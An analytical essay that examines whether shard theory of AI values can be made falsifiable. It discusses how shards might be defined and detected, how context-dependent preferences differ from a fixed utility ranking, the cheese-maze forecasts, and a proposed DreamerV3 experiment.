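Critics of shard theory suspect that it can explain any result. If a network follows reflexes, the theory's advocates can say that its shards were simple. If it pursues one goal everywhere, they can say that one shard took control. This danger is familiar in the study of behaviour. Gigerenzer (2024) argues in *Can psychology learn from the natural sciences?* that psychologists often want a theory without the effort of making it precise or the risk of seeing it refuted.

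### Finding a shard

Chan points out that nobody has defined a shard precisely or given a procedure for finding the shards in an agent. He isn't sure how he would identify one in a neural network, or even in himself. He asks for a formal version of the theory, however simple, and suggests looking for shards in small networks like those Langosco and colleagues trained.

Pope and Turner define a shard as a group of parts that come from similar past rewards and depend on context. Applying this definition to a network requires deciding when two rewards count as similar. The post *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* suggests in passing that we compare the changes that rewards make to the network. Training changes the weights in many small steps, and each step is a long list of numbers. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns a dictionary of patterns, could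 rebuild each list by adding up a few of the patterns, and each pattern would be a shard.

For example, suppose a network has only four weights and training changes them by (2, 2, 0, 0), then (0, 0, 3, 3), then (2, 2, 3, 3). All three changes can be built from two patterns, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). If the first change followed a reward for finding cheese and the second a reward for finding water, the patterns would be candidates for a cheese-shard and a water-shard. The third change would have strengthened both.

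This is much harder in a real network. The cheese network has 3.5 million weights, so every pattern would contain 3.5 million numbers, and training produces a huge number of changes to store. The post suggests studying only some of the weights, or training the autoencoder alongside the network and storing only the latest changes. A few patterns may also not be enough to rebuild each change, although Mukherjee and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning alters relatively few of a language model's weights.

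The post proposes this procedure but doesn't carry it out. The procedure would also pick up everything else that reward had changed, such as a better ability to recognise walls, so someone would still have to test whether each pattern depends on context and steers toward an outcome. But the proposal shows that Pope and Turner's definition can be turned into something a program could look for.

Chan's complaint is also less damaging than it sounds, because a behavioural test doesn't require anyone to locate a shard. Adams tested whether rats pressed a lever out of habit without having to find the habit in their brains. Experiments with route changes and trade-offs can also provide evidence against shards, if advocates first predict what the shards will do.

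### A word that covers both rivals

A shard can be anything from a single if-then rule to a planner with a world model. A network that contains only if-then rules is therefore made of shards, and so is a network in which one planning shard controls everything.

Chan describes shard theory as more general than other accounts of agents, because shards needn't be rational and may be inactive most of the time, but also narrower, because every value has to come from past rewards. That restriction matters for people, who might have inborn values, but it excludes very little in a network that starts with random weights and learns only from reward. Leon Lang (2023), in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, similarly thinks the definition yields interesting, falsifiable predictions about people. For networks trained with basic reinforcement learning, he finds it hard to extract any prediction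 that is both falsifiable and not obvious.

Evidence that an agent has a single goal might not refute the theory either, because some advocates expect planning shards to take control eventually and could say that the agent has reached a later stage. In the discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one participant accepts that the theory describes current language models fairly well, but objects that it doesn't rule out future models becoming maximizers. Another wonders whether it was meant to describe only an intermediate stage.

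Advocates can answer this complaint by separating the general formula from the claim they make with it. The formula that adds up shards includes a unified goal as a special case, in which every gating weight stays constant. A straight line is likewise a special case of a curve, yet measurements can show that a particular curve bends. The advocates' claim is that, in a stated kind of agent, some of the weights change with context by more than a stated amount, and the values they multiply steer toward outcomes. This claim would be false for an agent that had only reflexes or a unified goal, even though the word "shard" still applied to its parts.

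Lang recommends going further and treating shard theory as a set of related claims to judge one at a time. Someone could then accept, for instance, that agents rarely end up pursuing reward itself, but reject the claim that their values depend on context.

### One utility function for two rooms

Even the narrower claim faces a mathematical objection. Suppose a child prefers juice to a biscuit in the kitchen, but a biscuit to juice in the garden. We can represent her choices with four scores.

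| | Juice | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|
| In the kitchen | 2 | 1 |
| In the garden | 1 | 2 |

A shard theorist would say that her juice-shard is stronger in the kitchen and her biscuit-shard is stronger in the garden. But if we treat "juice in the kitchen" and "juice in the garden" as different outcomes, the same four numbers form one fixed ranking. As long as she has her snack in the same place she chooses it, both descriptions imply the same choices, so watching her can't distinguish them.

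The descriptions predict different choices when she is in one room and choosing what to have in the other. Suppose she is in the kitchen, choosing a snack for tomorrow's picnic in the garden. If she has a fixed ranking of the four outcomes, she will choose the biscuit, because a biscuit in the garden scores 2 and juice there scores 1. If her present surroundings determine the strength of her values, she will choose juice.

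In the second case she may also give up sweets to change her choice of picnic snack. When she goes out to the garden, she gives up a sweet to swap the juice for a biscuit, and when she comes back to the kitchen, she gives up another to swap it back. After three round trips she has lost six sweets and will still have juice at the picnic. With a fixed ranking of picnic snacks, she would give up a sweet for at most one swap.

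The test has a weakness. If thinking about the picnic activates the values she has in the garden, she will choose the biscuit while she is still in the kitchen and never pay to swap. Advocates of shard theory therefore have to say before the test whether an imagined garden counts as a context.

Someone determined to give her a unified goal could also include the room where she chooses in the outcome, so that she values "juice at the picnic, chosen in the kitchen". Any choice she makes can be explained this way, so the explanation predicts nothing. It also gives up the idea that one ranking of outcomes governs her choices in every context, because her ranking of picnic snacks now depends on which room she is in. If defenders of a unified goal can redefine outcomes after seeing the choices, their view is at least as hard to refute as shard theory.

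### Can simplicity decide?

When several descriptions fit an agent's past choices, we might prefer the simplest. Suppose researchers measure how much an agent values ten outcomes in each of ten contexts. A separate score for every combination of outcome and context takes 100 numbers, while a fixed ranking takes 10. Two shards take about 40, since each has a strength in ten contexts and a value for ten outcomes. If the fixed ranking fits nearly as well as the two shards, the shards add little. But if the shards fit much better than the fixed ranking and nearly as well as the 100 separate scores, they are worth the extra numbers.

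Shards would also let us predict values that nobody had measured yet, because outcomes that matter to the same shard should gain and lose value together. Suppose the child values a pouch of juice half as much in an unfamiliar room as in the kitchen. If the juice-shard is the only reason she values either a pouch or a cup of juice, the cup should also lose half its value in the unfamiliar room. A table with a separate score for every combination of outcome and context would not let us predict the cup's value from the pouch's.

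However, preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour can mislead. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an agent's behaviour can't be uniquely divided into what it wants and how it plans. An agent that wants juice and plans well behaves exactly like one that hates juice and always picks its worst plan. The researchers also show that neither a reasonable preference for simpler explanations nor observing the agent in more environments solves the problem, so observers have to add assumptions that they can't get from behaviour alone.

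The same difficulty affects any test of gating, since a child who ignores juice in the garden may want it less there or may just plan worse there. An experimenter can check that an agent knows where the juice is by asking it to repeat the location, but this assumes that the agent acts on what it says. The assumption is usually reasonable, but the experimenter should state it, because someone who rejects it can reject the result.

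In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their reasons is that goals can always be described in more detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, cheese right now, or just an end to its hunger. They also hold that several accounts of an agent's goals can be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context.

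Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the agent doesn't necessarily help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then gave the networks' raw weights to another classifier, which did no better than chance at identifying the task each network had learned. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that it leaves no recognisable pattern in the weights. But two networks can compute the same thing with very different weights, so raw weights are an unpromising place to look for goals. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the limits of their classifiers might explain the failure. Mini and colleagues had more success when they studied the activity of a single network as it solved mazes.

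The dispute over shards is still meaningful even if Rajcic and Søgaard are right that an agent has no one true goal. Two accounts that work equally well in familiar contexts can predict different choices in a new one, as they do for the picnic. An experimenter can check which is correct without settling what the agent really wants. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves favour observing how agents behave in realistic simulations as the constraints on them change.

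### A theory or a vocabulary?

The researcher Jacy Reese Anthis expects a theory to be a generalization that data could contradict. He thinks shard theory's advocates have mostly been developing a language for stating such a theory later. He compares this language to the causal diagrams that statisticians use, which help people state claims about cause and effect clearly but are not themselves such claims. He also suspects that Pope and Turner could have written "value" instead of "shard" in their main essay without losing much.

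Turner agreed that calling the current version a theory may have been a mistake, and that it isn't ready to make precise predictions. He thinks it does make informal ones, such as his prediction about mazes with red exits.

Ngo goes further and says shard theory isn't even a hypothesis, because it just restates what many machine learning researchers assume by default, that a network is a set of heuristics. Turner replies that this description usually suggests many shallow statistical rules, while he means rules that interlock and gradually build up intelligence. This is only a difference in emphasis unless someone says what interlocking rules can do that shallow ones can't. Finding a new route on the first attempt is a good candidate. If advocates commit to that, they are predicting something that doesn't follow from the claim that networks learn heuristics.

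Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, asked whether sharding is a way to interpret any network, or a claim true of some networks and false of others. He also asked what the idea predicts that the standard picture of reinforcement learning plus supervised learning doesn't.

The best way to answer Roger is to describe a network without shards, or at least without gating. The agents in Brown and Young's mazes came close, since a single score for each object predicted most of their choices regardless of what else was in the maze. This result would have disproved a prediction that an object's value to these agents would depend heavily on which other object was present, whereas a mere vocabulary can't be disproved that way.

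Other critics complain that most of what is true in shard theory is old, and that its new terms make the earlier research harder to find. They may be right, but an idea's age doesn't affect whether it can be tested.

### Explaining people after the fact

Pope and Turner use shard theory to explain why people care more about a child drowning in front of them than about strangers far away. They argue that many of the relevant past rewards came from helping children and making them happy, mostly face to face, so the resulting shard is most active when a child is nearby.

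A commenter objected that shard theory's proponents hadn't considered other explanations for why seeing a child drown moves us. We might imagine ourselves in the child's place, find any emergency alarming, or expect to feel guilty if we walk away. Nobody has a record of all the rewards in a person's life, so it is also easy to imagine a history that explains whatever that person does.

Pope and Turner anticipated this worry with an invented claim, that sunflowers make people timid. They looked for past rewards that would have strengthened timidity around sunflowers, found none, and concluded that no such shard exists. The theory therefore can't be used to explain just any claim. The commenter wasn't convinced, and suggested that sunflowers might remind people of calm places away from school and work. Turner asked how that would make anybody timid.

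Turner has the stronger argument here, because a pleasant association doesn't explain timidity. But ruling out the sunflower claim doesn't show much, since nobody believes it and rival theories would rule it out too. The theory's predictions also depend on the person's history. Someone who grew up near a field of sunflowers where bullies left her alone if she kept quiet might well become timid around sunflowers.

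Real findings make a better test, and one of them shows why a plausible history isn't enough. People often carry on with a failing project because of what they have already put into it (the *sunk cost fallacy*), and Navarro and Fantino found similar behaviour in pigeons in 2005. A shard theorist might suggest that people learn this because parents and teachers praise children for finishing what they start. But praise can't explain the behaviour in general, because pigeons don't receive it.

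In the experiment, a pigeon pecked a key for food. The number of pecks required varied from trial to trial, and the pigeon could peck another key to escape to a new trial. Its best strategy was to escape if 10 pecks had produced nothing. If half the trials pay out after 10 pecks and the rest require at least 40, for example, a pigeon that stays after 10 unrewarded pecks needs at least 30 more to get food. One that always escapes at that point needs an average of only 20 pecks on the food key per meal. Every pigeon escaped after 10 pecks when the key changed colour after 10, 40 and 80, but some kept pecking when the colour stayed the same.

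The pigeon results are evidence against the explanation from praise, but not against shard theory itself. Its advocates could say instead that continued pecking had sometimes led to food, which strengthened persistence. But they would again be choosing a history after seeing the result. The effect of the colours also suggests that the pigeons kept going partly because they had lost track of how much they had pecked, which would be a problem with their knowledge, not their values.

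When a reader asked for falsifiable predictions, a defender replied that the best way to refute the theory was to disprove its assumptions. If the brain didn't use reinforcement learning, or if evolution had built in most of our values as separate modules, the theory's account of human values would fail. The defender admitted that experiments on the shards themselves are difficult, because a person's shards depend so much on her history that the theory rules out few values or actions. Testing the assumptions is worthwhile, but it can do more to damage the theory than to support it, because the brain could use reinforcement learning and still produce only habits or a single goal.

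A trained network's history is much easier to discover. Researchers can record every reward it receives and train another copy with different rewards to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. This is harder with language models, because they also learn from vast amounts of text.

### Forecasts that can be graded

A commenter on the maze project told Turner that undefined words like "motivation" make it hard to tell whether he is right. Turner accepted that the theory needs more precision, but replied that an informal idea can still lead to a prediction that people can grade. He cited two of his earlier predictions, which were roughly that the mouse would tend to go to the 5 × 5 area at the top right and search for cheese once there, and that it would sometimes pursue cheese and sometimes go to the corner.

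The prediction that the mouse would sometimes go to the cheese and sometimes to the top right is clear, and it came true. The prediction that it "tends" to go to the top right is harder to grade because it doesn't include a percentage. When the cheese was outside that area and the mouse had to choose, it still reached the cheese in 71.4% of mazes, so whether the prediction was right depends on what "tends" means.

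Even a clearly successful prediction may not favour shard theory over its rivals. One of the forecasters, who reasoned from how convolutional networks work, also expected the mouse to head for the top right in general and to go to the cheese when it was near. The forecaster had talked to the team about its results, so the prediction may not have been fully independent. But if people can reach the same forecast without shard theory, the forecast's success is little evidence for the theory.

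Another reader asked whether the team had also written down the assumptions behind its forecasts, in the form "if this assumption holds, I expect that result". Without that record, a forecaster who turns out to be wrong can blame whichever assumption they like least.

Suppose a team predicts that the mouse will take the cheese more often when the cheese is closer in a straight line, and the prediction fails. The team might say that distance affects the network in some other way, or that the test mazes were too strange. Those excuses would be harder to make if the team had written, "If straight-line distance controls the cheese-shard, and the mouse does equally well in these mazes when the cheese is its only target, then halving the distance will raise its rate of taking the cheese by at least 5 percentage points." The team could check the mouse's ability separately. If the mouse passed that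 check but the prediction still failed, the failure would count against the idea that distance controls the shard.

### A bet on a stronger maze agent

The critic who wanted to repeat the maze experiment with DreamerV3 thought Turner's team had studied a weak learner. DreamerV3 trains three networks, one to model the environment, one to estimate how well things are going, and one to choose actions. The critic expected better algorithms to produce agents that look more like pure reward maximizers. They put the original network's success rate at finding the cheese in test mazes at 69%, and so expected DreamerV3 to exceed that.

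The critic was willing to bet at even odds that DreamerV3 would find the cheese more than 90% of the time, and gave a 20% chance that it would do so more than 99% of the time. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by a rate above 90% and very surprised by one above 99%. He had looked at only a few figures from the DreamerV3 paper, and offered to study the algorithm and name his odds if they disagreed enough to bet.

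Turner and the critic may not have disagreed enough for the result to settle much. Suppose "somewhat surprised" means that Turner gave a rate above 90% a 20% chance. Such a rate would be 2.5 times as likely on the critic's view as on Turner's, so a reader who started out thinking the two views equally plausible should become about 71% confident in the critic's. A rate below 90% should make the same reader about 62% confident in Turner's.

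The success rate would also be an indirect test of shards. A high rate would show that the mouse pursues cheese in nearly all these mazes, but not that it would do so in other settings. A low rate might only mean that it was bad at solving unfamiliar mazes. Turner also thinks an agent made of shards can be very good at choosing actions by their consequences, so he could accept a skilful DreamerV3 mouse without giving up the theory.

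The pattern of the DreamerV3 mouse's failures would be more informative. If the three distances that predict the original mouse's choices also predicted when it passed up the cheese, the original result would look less like a quirk of one kind of network. If they didn't, the result might not extend to stronger learners. The critic expected most of the statistics not to carry over and suggested comparing the two agents' behavior in mazes where both miss the cheese.

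Turner said that neither outcome would much strengthen or weaken shard theory for language models. Developers of language models mostly use simpler reinforcement learning algorithms, and their models improve largely through more data and more parameters. A theory can reasonably be limited to certain kinds of training, but the limit has to apply to favourable results too. If a DreamerV3 mouse that always wanted cheese would be weak evidence about language models, then so is a simpler mouse that sometimes prefers the corner.

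The code for DreamerV3 and for the mazes was available, and the critic offered a small bounty, but nobody appears to have published the experiment. The closest later work is *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, which includes a new version of the cheese maze. Running DreamerV3 on that version wouldn't settle the bet. The new mazes are all the same size and are made of randomly placed blocks, so there can be several equally short routes to the cheese, and there may be no single square where the mouse has to choose between the cheese and the corner.

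### A version that could fail

Advocates of shard theory could meet most of these complaints by committing themselves to the following before a test:

1. The kind of agent and the stage of training that the claim covers. If it excludes agents whose values have already merged, there must be a way to recognise those agents without looking at the test result.
2. Which rewards in the training record count as similar, and therefore which shards the agent should have.
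3. Which features of the input activate each shard, and whether an imagined or described setting can activate it.
4. What outcome each shard aims at, such as any cheese or only cheese near a wall.
5. How the shards combine, for example by adding up their bids or by letting the strongest one win.
6. How much the agent's trade-offs must change between contexts, and how often it must find a new route when the old one closes.
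7. What will count as ignorance or lack of skill, so that nobody can use either as an excuse later.

Suppose researchers reward a network for collecting keys in mazes with red floors and gems in mazes with blue floors. Advocates might predict that it will give up at least twice as many gems for a key on red floors as on blue ones, when both are equally easy to reach. They might also predict that, on red floors, it will get past a new wall to reach the key in at least 80% of the mazes it can solve when the key is the only object.

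The prediction about gating would be false if the network traded keys for gems at the same rate on both floors, and the prediction about steering would be false if it kept running into the new wall. A floor with equal amounts of red and blue could test how the shards combine. If the network adds up their bids and each shard is half as active there, it should trade at a rate between the other two. If only the strongest shard determines the action, the network should treat most such floors as if they were all red or all blue.

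The figures of twice and 80% are arbitrary, and advocates could reasonably choose others, but they have to choose them before running the network. Otherwise, an advocate could interpret a ratio of only 1.2 between the rates as gating, and a critic could attribute a ratio of 3 to a difference in difficulty.
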